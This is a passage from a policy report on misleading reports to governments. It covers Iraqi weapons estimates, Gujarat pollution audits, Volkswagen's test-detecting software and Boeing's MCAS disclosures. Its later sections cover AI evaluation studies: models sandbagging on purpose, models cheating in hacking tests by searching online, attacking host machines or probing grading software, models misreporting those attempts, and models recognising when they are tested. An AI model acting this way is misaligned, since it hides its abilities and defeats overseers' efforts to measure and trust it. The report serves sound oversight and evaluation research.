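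Past experience had made intelligence analysts suspicious of Iraq. Inspectors who entered the country after the Gulf War in 1991 found a nuclear programme much more advanced than Western intelligence had realised. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when it admitted to some under pressure from inspectors and then disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected. Kamel also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. They could not confirm this, because Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 secretly and without proper records. By 2002, analysts were treating gaps in the paperwork as signs of hidden weapons.

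Saddam had reasons to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had weapons. According to the Survey Group, he considered Iran the greatest threat, and he told an FBI interrogator after his capture that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. He wanted one enemy to suspect that he had weapons while persuading another that he didn't, as the theory of strategic ambiguity predicts. But he did not consistently pretend to have them. Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had none, which was essentially true, and by then Saddam had told his own generals the same, which dismayed some who had counted on using them. Hardly anyone believed the declaration because his government had lied so often.

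Poor sources made the error worse. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the claim about mobile biological factories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on his reports but wouldn't let American analysts question him. Some CIA officers doubted him before the war, but their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the claim to the UN in February 2003. Curveball later admitted inventing it. American military intelligence had labelled another source a fabricator in 2002, but his information still went into the estimate.

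The agencies' case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, correctly judged that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the case for a revived programme. The classified estimate included these dissents, but the public version issued that month omitted or softened them.

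The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it didn't examine how politicians had used the intelligence. A Senate committee did so in 2008, and its majority concluded that President George W. Bush and his officials had repeatedly claimed more than the intelligence supported, for example about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Most of the committee's Republicans disagreed. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. The analysts were mostly mistaken, whereas Curveball lied. Some politicians overstated the evidence to the public, but whether any did so knowingly remains in dispute.

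Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. On 7 March 2003 their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of mobile or underground weapons factories, and that he needed months to finish. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspectors, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He thought the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges, and said that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

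Blix did not declare Iraq free of weapons. In January he had complained that Iraq didn't seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he listed chemical bombs and anthrax that it couldn't account for, but he said that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist. Supporters of war emphasised the missing material, while opponents emphasised the empty sites. The invasion began less than two weeks after the March briefing, so the inspectors never had the months Blix had asked for. But they had already visited many of the places that American intelligence considered most suspicious, and what they found should have lowered confidence in the estimate.

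### The limits of case histories

Historians know only about the errors that were eventually exposed, often through an unusual event. The Soviet Union's collapse helped to reveal its biological programme, and an invasion allowed investigators to search Iraq. A state that hid a weapon well, never used it and later dismantled it would leave no case to study.

The missing cases may also differ from the known ones. If governments received 50 overestimates and 50 underestimates, and historians exposed 80% of the overestimates but only 20% of the underestimates, the known record would contain 40 overestimates and 10 underestimates. A reader might then conclude that overestimating was four times as common. Nobody knows the real proportions. Three of the four cases here are overestimates, which shows very little about how often governments make each kind of error.

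Looking only at famous cases also leaves out errors that had no consequences and reports that were correct. Garthoff lists American overestimates of Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters in the 1950s, and underestimates of military spending and medium bombers. He writes that none had an important influence on national policy, and few people remember them. Someone who studied only the bomber and missile gaps would think false estimates matter more than they usually do.

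Current or former CIA staff wrote much of the history of the bomber and missile gaps, and in their accounts the CIA usually corrects the Air Force. The numbers broadly support this, but the Army's and Navy's missile estimates were more accurate than the CIA's.

Even a well-documented case doesn't show what leaders would have done with a true report. Bush said during his 2004 election campaign that he would still have invaded Iraq had he known what the searchers found. He had a political reason to say so, and without weapons as a justification he might have lost the support of Congress or of Britain. But regime change had been official American policy since 1998, and his deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told an interviewer in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons as the one reason everyone could agree on.

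Leaders who believed similar reports made different decisions, which suggests that other factors also influenced them. French and German officials also suspected that Iraq had kept some forbidden weapons, but their governments opposed the war. In November 1957 a panel of experts used inflated missile figures to urge Eisenhower to raise military spending by half, but he largely ignored its advice. The estimates were still too high when Kennedy took office. Within weeks he asked Congress for more missiles, and he continued to expand the force after satellites had revealed the true number of Soviet missiles.

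## False test results in regulated industries

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution reports in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists changed how half of a group of factories got their auditors, then measured both what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted. They came close to testing what happens when accurate reports replace inaccurate ones, which is impossible for past decisions such as Kennedy's response to the missile estimates of 1960.

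### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996 the state's more polluting plants had to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

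Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the audits were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow up on them.

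The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one for 2009 and 2010. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever their reports contained. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

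Late in the second year the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 73% of those plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range, and 59% over the limit. This ruled out the innocent explanation for the auditors' results, that many plants were spending just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal when the true figure was about 56%, so roughly 29% of readings were false reports of compliance.

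Under the new system, that gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had no reason to please the owner. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and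 colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Accurate reports changed behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

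The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every treated plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Some parts would probably fail without the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work even with a flat fee. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, since reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when that pay began. But it began for every treated plant at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

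According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the board made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015 and required checks on their work. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the United States, carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model, and they carry out most of the required tests themselves. The EPA repeats tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2015). These repeats were almost useless for Volkswagen's diesels, because the company had designed the cars to pass.

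In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, with nobody steering. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts road emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

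According to a US criminal complaint described by Automotive Fleet, the scheme began in 2006. Engineers in Germany were developing a "clean" diesel for American buyers and realised that they couldn't meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007, so they began work on software that would detect whether a car was being tested on rollers or driven on the road.

The cars had been on sale for several years before outsiders noticed. In 2013 a team at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the ICCT, under a contract worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on roads in California, taking one nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted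 nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both Volkswagens had passed in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or near the standard on most routes, so the standard could be met on the road.

These results showed that the laboratory figures were misleading, but a faulty part could have caused the difference between laboratory and road emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why. The threat of losing a year's sales led the company to admit the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the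 university's report.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiring to mislead the EPA and customers, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars with false statements about their emissions (Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*). The case clearly meets the standard for misreporting. The false results almost certainly changed the government's decision, since the EPA doesn't certify cars with software that cheats emissions tests.

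The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of American cars at about 590,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company had already agreed in 2016 to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion. Together these sums come to roughly $32,000 per car. A loss that large should deter a company even if the chance of detection is low, so the people responsible probably thought detection very unlikely or didn't expect to bear the loss themselves. They had some reason to think they wouldn't be caught, because regulators kept repeating a test that the cars could detect.

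The EPA responded by telling carmakers it would add tests to find such software, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. It declined to tell them what the tests would be.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their position made the nose rise during a sharp, spiralling turn at high speed. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the tail. Passenger flights don't make such turns, but the aircraft had to handle them safely to get approval.

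At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, one group decided whether the Boeing 737 MAX was airworthy, and another decided how much training pilots would need to switch to it from the older 737. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, which includes facts the company admitted, concerns what Boeing told the training group.

Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training would have required sessions in a full flight simulator, making the aircraft less attractive to airlines that already flew the 737. Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million.

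In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only in high-speed turns, at 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. It later lowered the minimum to 0.2 so that the software could also operate around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

Until November 2016, the two Boeing pilots who dealt with the training group also didn't know that MCAS could operate at low speed. That month the chief technical pilot noticed it doing so in a simulator, and told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.

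That was a fair description of an honest error, but neither man corrected it. Within a week the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its training report, saying it operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. The pilots' manuals didn't mention it either, and most pilots didn't know it existed until after the first crash (Michigan Public, 2021).

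On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

Boeing admitted in 2021 that it had conspired, through the two pilots, to defraud the training group, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, and no court has found the other pilot guilty of the misreporting.

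A House of Representatives committee's 2020 report criticised Boeing's management for secrecy and cost-cutting, and the FAA for weak supervision. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure, with results he considered catastrophic. The committee found that several of the employees doing certification work knew about the test and did not tell the FAA.

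If the training group had known the truth, it might well have required simulator training, as the FAA did when it let the aircraft fly again in 2020. That decision came after two crashes, so it is imperfect evidence of what the group would have done in 2017. Training also might not have been enough. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, yet the Ethiopian crew still lost control. Better training could have made the aircraft's dependence on one sensor less dangerous, but it couldn't have removed that design fault.

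The Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company* records the department's decision in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to enforce a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors then replaced it with a $1.1 billion agreement not to prosecute, described in California Insider's *Boeing Signs $1.1 Billion Non-Prosecution Deal in 737 MAX Crash Case*. Some of the victims' families objected, but the judge reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025.

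### Testers paid by those they test

| | Who held the missing information | Who paid the tester | How closely the test resembled real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plants and their auditors | The plant | Fairly closely, but the plant knew the date of the visit |
| Volkswagen | Company staff | Volkswagen for its own tests, the government for repeats | Poorly, since the cars could recognise the test |
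| Boeing | Boeing and the FAA's airworthiness staff | The government, for the training group | Poorly for MCAS, since the group didn't know it worked at low speed |

In Gujarat the auditor's income depended on the plant's approval, and false reports became much rarer when the experiment broke that link and added checks. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict exists wherever a company hires its own auditor, which as far as they know is how every such market works. They cite research on two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

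Changing who paid the testers would not have been enough to stop Volkswagen and Boeing from misleading regulators. The EPA's laboratory staff and the FAA's training group already worked for the government and gained nothing from a favourable result. Volkswagen misled the EPA with a car that behaved differently during the test, and Boeing misled the FAA by leaving out a fact its staff needed to know what to look for.

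The larger difference is in what the testers could measure for themselves. An outsider with the right equipment can sample pollution as it leaves a plant or an exhaust pipe. MCAS was inside the aircraft's control system, and the training group depended on Boeing to say when it would operate. The group's misunderstanding was discovered only after people had died.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers often choose their outside evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator may need the developer's permission to test the next model. Random assignment and payment from a common fund would weaken the incentive to be lenient. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. A regulator would also have too few reports to detect the kind of suspicious clustering found across hundreds of plants.

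The Volkswagen case shows the limits of repeating a developer's own evaluation. Repeating it can reveal that the developer recorded the wrong score, but a model that behaves well only on that evaluation will pass again. Changing the test without notice is more likely to catch such a model. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, a difficulty the EPA didn't face with Volkswagen, whose engineers had to write the software that recognised the test.

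An agency that regulates AI could learn from the Boeing case to ask what has changed since the last report. A developer might accurately describe a model in March and then, in May, give it new tools that let it do much more. Unless the developer has a duty to update the report, the agency may keep relying on a description that is no longer true. Sending the update to another part of government, as Boeing did, doesn't solve the problem.

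The EPA could also refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new cars until the company explained the discrepancy. Many AI agencies lack this kind of power. CAISI, for example, has no certificate to withhold if a developer's answers don't satisfy it.

The biggest difference is that emissions have an agreed measure. The law limits nitrogen oxides in a defined unit, and two competent technicians sampling the same exhaust at the same time should get nearly the same number. Driving conditions do affect emissions, and one of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit depending on the route. But ordinary variation in driving did not explain why a car that passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit so heavily on every route.

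Gujarat's method of paying auditors for accuracy would be hard to copy for AI, because a capability score depends much more on the tester's effort than a pollution reading does, as in the invented example with scores of 12 and 55. If an agency paid AI evaluators for agreeing with one another, they could all earn the bonus by making the same minimal effort. The agency could instead reward the highest score that another team can reproduce, at least for skills that are hard to fake.

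The result of a safety test on an AI model's safeguards depends on which attacks the testers thought of. A team that tries 1,000 known attacks can report exactly how many succeeded. If a second team then gets through with a new attack, the two results don't conflict, and an agency can't tell from either how many other attacks would work.

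## Experiments on the reliability of AI evaluations

In the invented case, a model scored 12 with one team of testers and 55 with another because the second team worked harder. Real scores can also be too low because a model hides a skill, or too high because it cheats. Researchers study these errors by building models whose true ability they know, or by scoring the same test under different rules.

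### Models that underperform on purpose

In an early experiment, described in *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) told several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities and to answer everything else normally. Their scores fell on the dangerous subjects but not on general ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities, and this carried over to questions outside the training material, including those in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Models could also aim for a chosen score, so a dishonest developer whose model had to score below 40 could report 30, which would look less suspicious than zero.

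These experiments don't show whether models sandbag unprompted. UK AISI searched its records of past tests, across many models and tasks, for overt signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no evidence of it, although some models had recognised that they were being tested and some had given "soft refusals". But a model that sandbags well may leave no overt signs.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to find the sandbaggers. In a practice round with simple models, the second team identified one sandbagger, suspected the other and flagged no benign models. For the main round, the first team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave some of the benign models odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 hours of work, the second team had judged only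 one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three benign models and judged only one model fit for release, which was a sandbagger.

One of the models that was not hiding its abilities was a small model padded to look like a larger one. The investigators expected it to be more capable than it was, so they mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate underperformance. An agency that is convinced a developer has a powerful model could make the same mistake.

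The detectives did somewhat better once they could train the models themselves. Training on one correct answer revealed everything that one of the sandbaggers had been hiding. Later analysis showed that it would also have worked on the other, but the detectives ran out of time to try it and finished with two correct judgements out of five. On a difficult science test, the training also added 10 percentage points to the score of a model that was hiding nothing. It would have added about 35 points for the sandbagger they missed, which had been hiding only 13. A large rise in score after training may therefore mean that the model had been hiding something, that it learned something, or both.

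Ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate. The contest also resembles a developer deceiving testers more than a model doing so. A model that sandbagged on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might resist attempts to bring out its skills. AISI's own summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reports that methods that looked only at a model's answers largely failed, and that the more promising ones need access to the model's internal workings or training, which outside testers often don't get.

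Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't help much. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. One model falsely confessed on 3 of the questions, and a smaller model did so on 6.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for detecting models that deceptively appear safer than they are. The researchers instructed models to behave with maximum caution during a safety test, then compared each model's pattern of answers with those of about 170 others. A model that fails questions most models pass, and passes ones most models fail, has an improbable pattern even if its total score looks normal. When models were cautious on only some questions, the method caught at least 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of honest models. It mostly misses models that are more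 cautious on every question, which an auditor can detect only by comparing the results with the model's earlier ones.

How useful such a test would be depends on how common the deception is. Suppose 5 models in 100 are deceptive. The test would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the 95 honest ones, so only about 30% of the flagged models would be deceptive. A flag might justify investigating a model further, but it would hardly be enough to accuse the model of deception.

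### Models that cheat

In July 2026 UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. In each exercise, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers while following set rules. The analysis counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the exercise to get the answer. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the testing software for leaks of the answer.

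Every model in the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

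When asked, the models did not reliably report their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it.

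The institute's staff read the transcripts of its capability evaluations to keep cheating from inflating its published results. For this analysis, they also used a second AI model to search for cheating, and checked that model against cases people had already found. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it has published. This assurance is reasonable, but it can't cover a method of cheating that neither the staff nor the monitoring model recognised. The institute also says that reading transcripts takes time, and testers under pressure to keep up with releases may not have enough.

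### One model, three scores

METR, the independent testing organisation, encountered the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

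GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
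| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, and the lowest is about the same as the figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly and cheated only because that was quicker. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval for 71 hours is so wide.

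METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An independent tester whose own measurement had failed therefore had to rely partly on the developer's measurements.

Measured rates of cheating also vary between benchmarks. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark on which the same model cheated about 30% of the time. Both figures may be correct, because the benchmarks use different exercises, but a minister who saw only one figure would get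 a very different impression of the model from a minister who saw only the other.

### When a model knows it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it by asking models to sort records of past conversations and tasks into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from UK AISI, gave 746 such records to 12 models. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means that, given a record of a test and a record of real use, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

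*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports one laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six fairly small models whose internal workings are open to researchers. All six distinguished tests from ordinary conversation internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it, so a model that never mentions being tested may still have detected the test.

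A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a government only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In an exercise described in the LessWrong post, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added one line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and the post calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make the model look much more honest than it is.

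OpenAI found that a test can also make models look less careful than they are in real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. In 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. Yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

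The likely explanation is that many models misjudged what the test was for. When they realised that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. Some instead thought the test was about resisting planted instructions, a common form of attack on AI systems, and those respected the warnings only 23% of the time, presumably because they took them for part of the attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

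*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's behaviour hardly changes when the model says it is being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may be why results vary so much between models. For now, testers can't assume that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer, or correct for it with a standard adjustment to the score.

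Evaluators sometimes cannot honestly give a score. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was well behaved, because the model so often spoke of being tested that the results would have been unreliable. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said that a later model that misbehaved much less could worry it more, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

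### How the tester's effort moves the score

Elicitation affects scores even when a model isn't sandbagging. In the sandbagging contest, participants trying to detect sandbagging tested many instructions to see which ones raised a model's score. Irrelevant text, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, which the participants hadn't expected. Different models also responded to different instructions. One small model that wasn't sandbagging scored 10 points higher on a set of reasoning questions after being trained on a single programming example.

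The wording of questions can affect an evaluation's result more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, could lower a model's measured awareness by up to 0.08. The three OpenAI models they tested differed by only 0.05, so a tester who used the same questions for all three could have ranked them in the wrong order.

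Giving a model more time to reason may produce a better measurement of its skill, but it can also introduce new errors. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models tend to exploit loopholes slightly more often when they reason for longer, so testers may have more cheating to remove from the results.

Safety tests done with little effort usually make a model look safer. Many tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model might refuse at first and then comply as the user gradually rephrases the request.

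### Honest errors and convenient choices

A developer can follow good practice and still report a number that is badly wrong. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what this does to an agency that acts when a model crosses a danger threshold. In their theory, tests reveal only a minimum level of danger, and the chance of noticing that a model has crossed the threshold depends on how far past it the model is and how sensitive the tests are. If sensitivity is constant, the chance is

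1 − e^(−*kd*),

where *d* is the distance past the threshold and *k* is the sensitivity. Suppose the threshold is 40 and *k* is 0.1. The tests would reveal a model with a true level of 55 about 78% of the time, but one at 45 only 39% of the time. A model would have to be about 7 points over the threshold before the agency had an even chance of finding out. Bova and colleagues describe two resulting errors, estimates that are too low and warnings that come too late. Their model doesn't cover cheating, which could make estimates too high.

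A developer that wants a particular result can shift the score further than this by choosing among several defensible methods. For example, on a new set of 100 exercises, a model might solve 30 honestly, solve 15 by cheating, refuse 10 and fail 45. The table shows its score under different rules.

| | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 30% | 33% |
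| Cheating left out | 35% | 40% |
| Cheating counts as success | 45% | 50% |

A company with a 40% threshold can report 30% and release the model, or tell investors 50%. Either figure would be hard to call false, and an outsider who sees only the final number can't tell whether the company picked the rule that produced it after seeing the results.

Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them, which gave readers far more than "11.3 hours" would have. To judge a score, an official needs to know at least the following:

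- Which version of the model the testers used, and whether its safeguards were on.
- How many attempts, how much time and which tools the model had, whether anyone trained it for the task, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.
- How the testers scored refusals, cheating and faulty exercises, when they settled on those rules, and what the score would be under other reasonable ones.
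- How they looked for cheating and sandbagging, how often the method misses known cases, and how often it raises false alarms.
- How often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether its results differed when it did.
- How uncertain the result is, and what other tests the developer ran but left out.
- Who did the testing, what access they had, and who could change or block the report.

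The amount of effort and the scoring rules matter most when a score is close to a threshold. If a model scores 5 under every reasonable method and the threshold is 40, an official can worry less about the scoring rule and more about sandbagging.

An independent tester's name can make a report look more independent than it is. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result and understood the review to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

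## AI capability claims that moved governments

Officials rarely have full information when they first react to a claim about an AI system. In January 2025, President Trump commented on a Chinese company's cheap new model a week after its release. In June 2026, his administration forced an American company to withdraw a model about a day after hearing that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Both claims were at least partly true, and people mostly disagreed about what they meant.

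### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model in December 2024. Training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The claim is at least consistent with the other numbers in the report. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of V3's size on that much text takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Doing them in 2.788 million chip-hours would require each chip to run at about a third of its top rated speed at standard precision, which is realistic. But the amount of text is also DeepSeek's own figure, so this check can't show that the company counted honestly.

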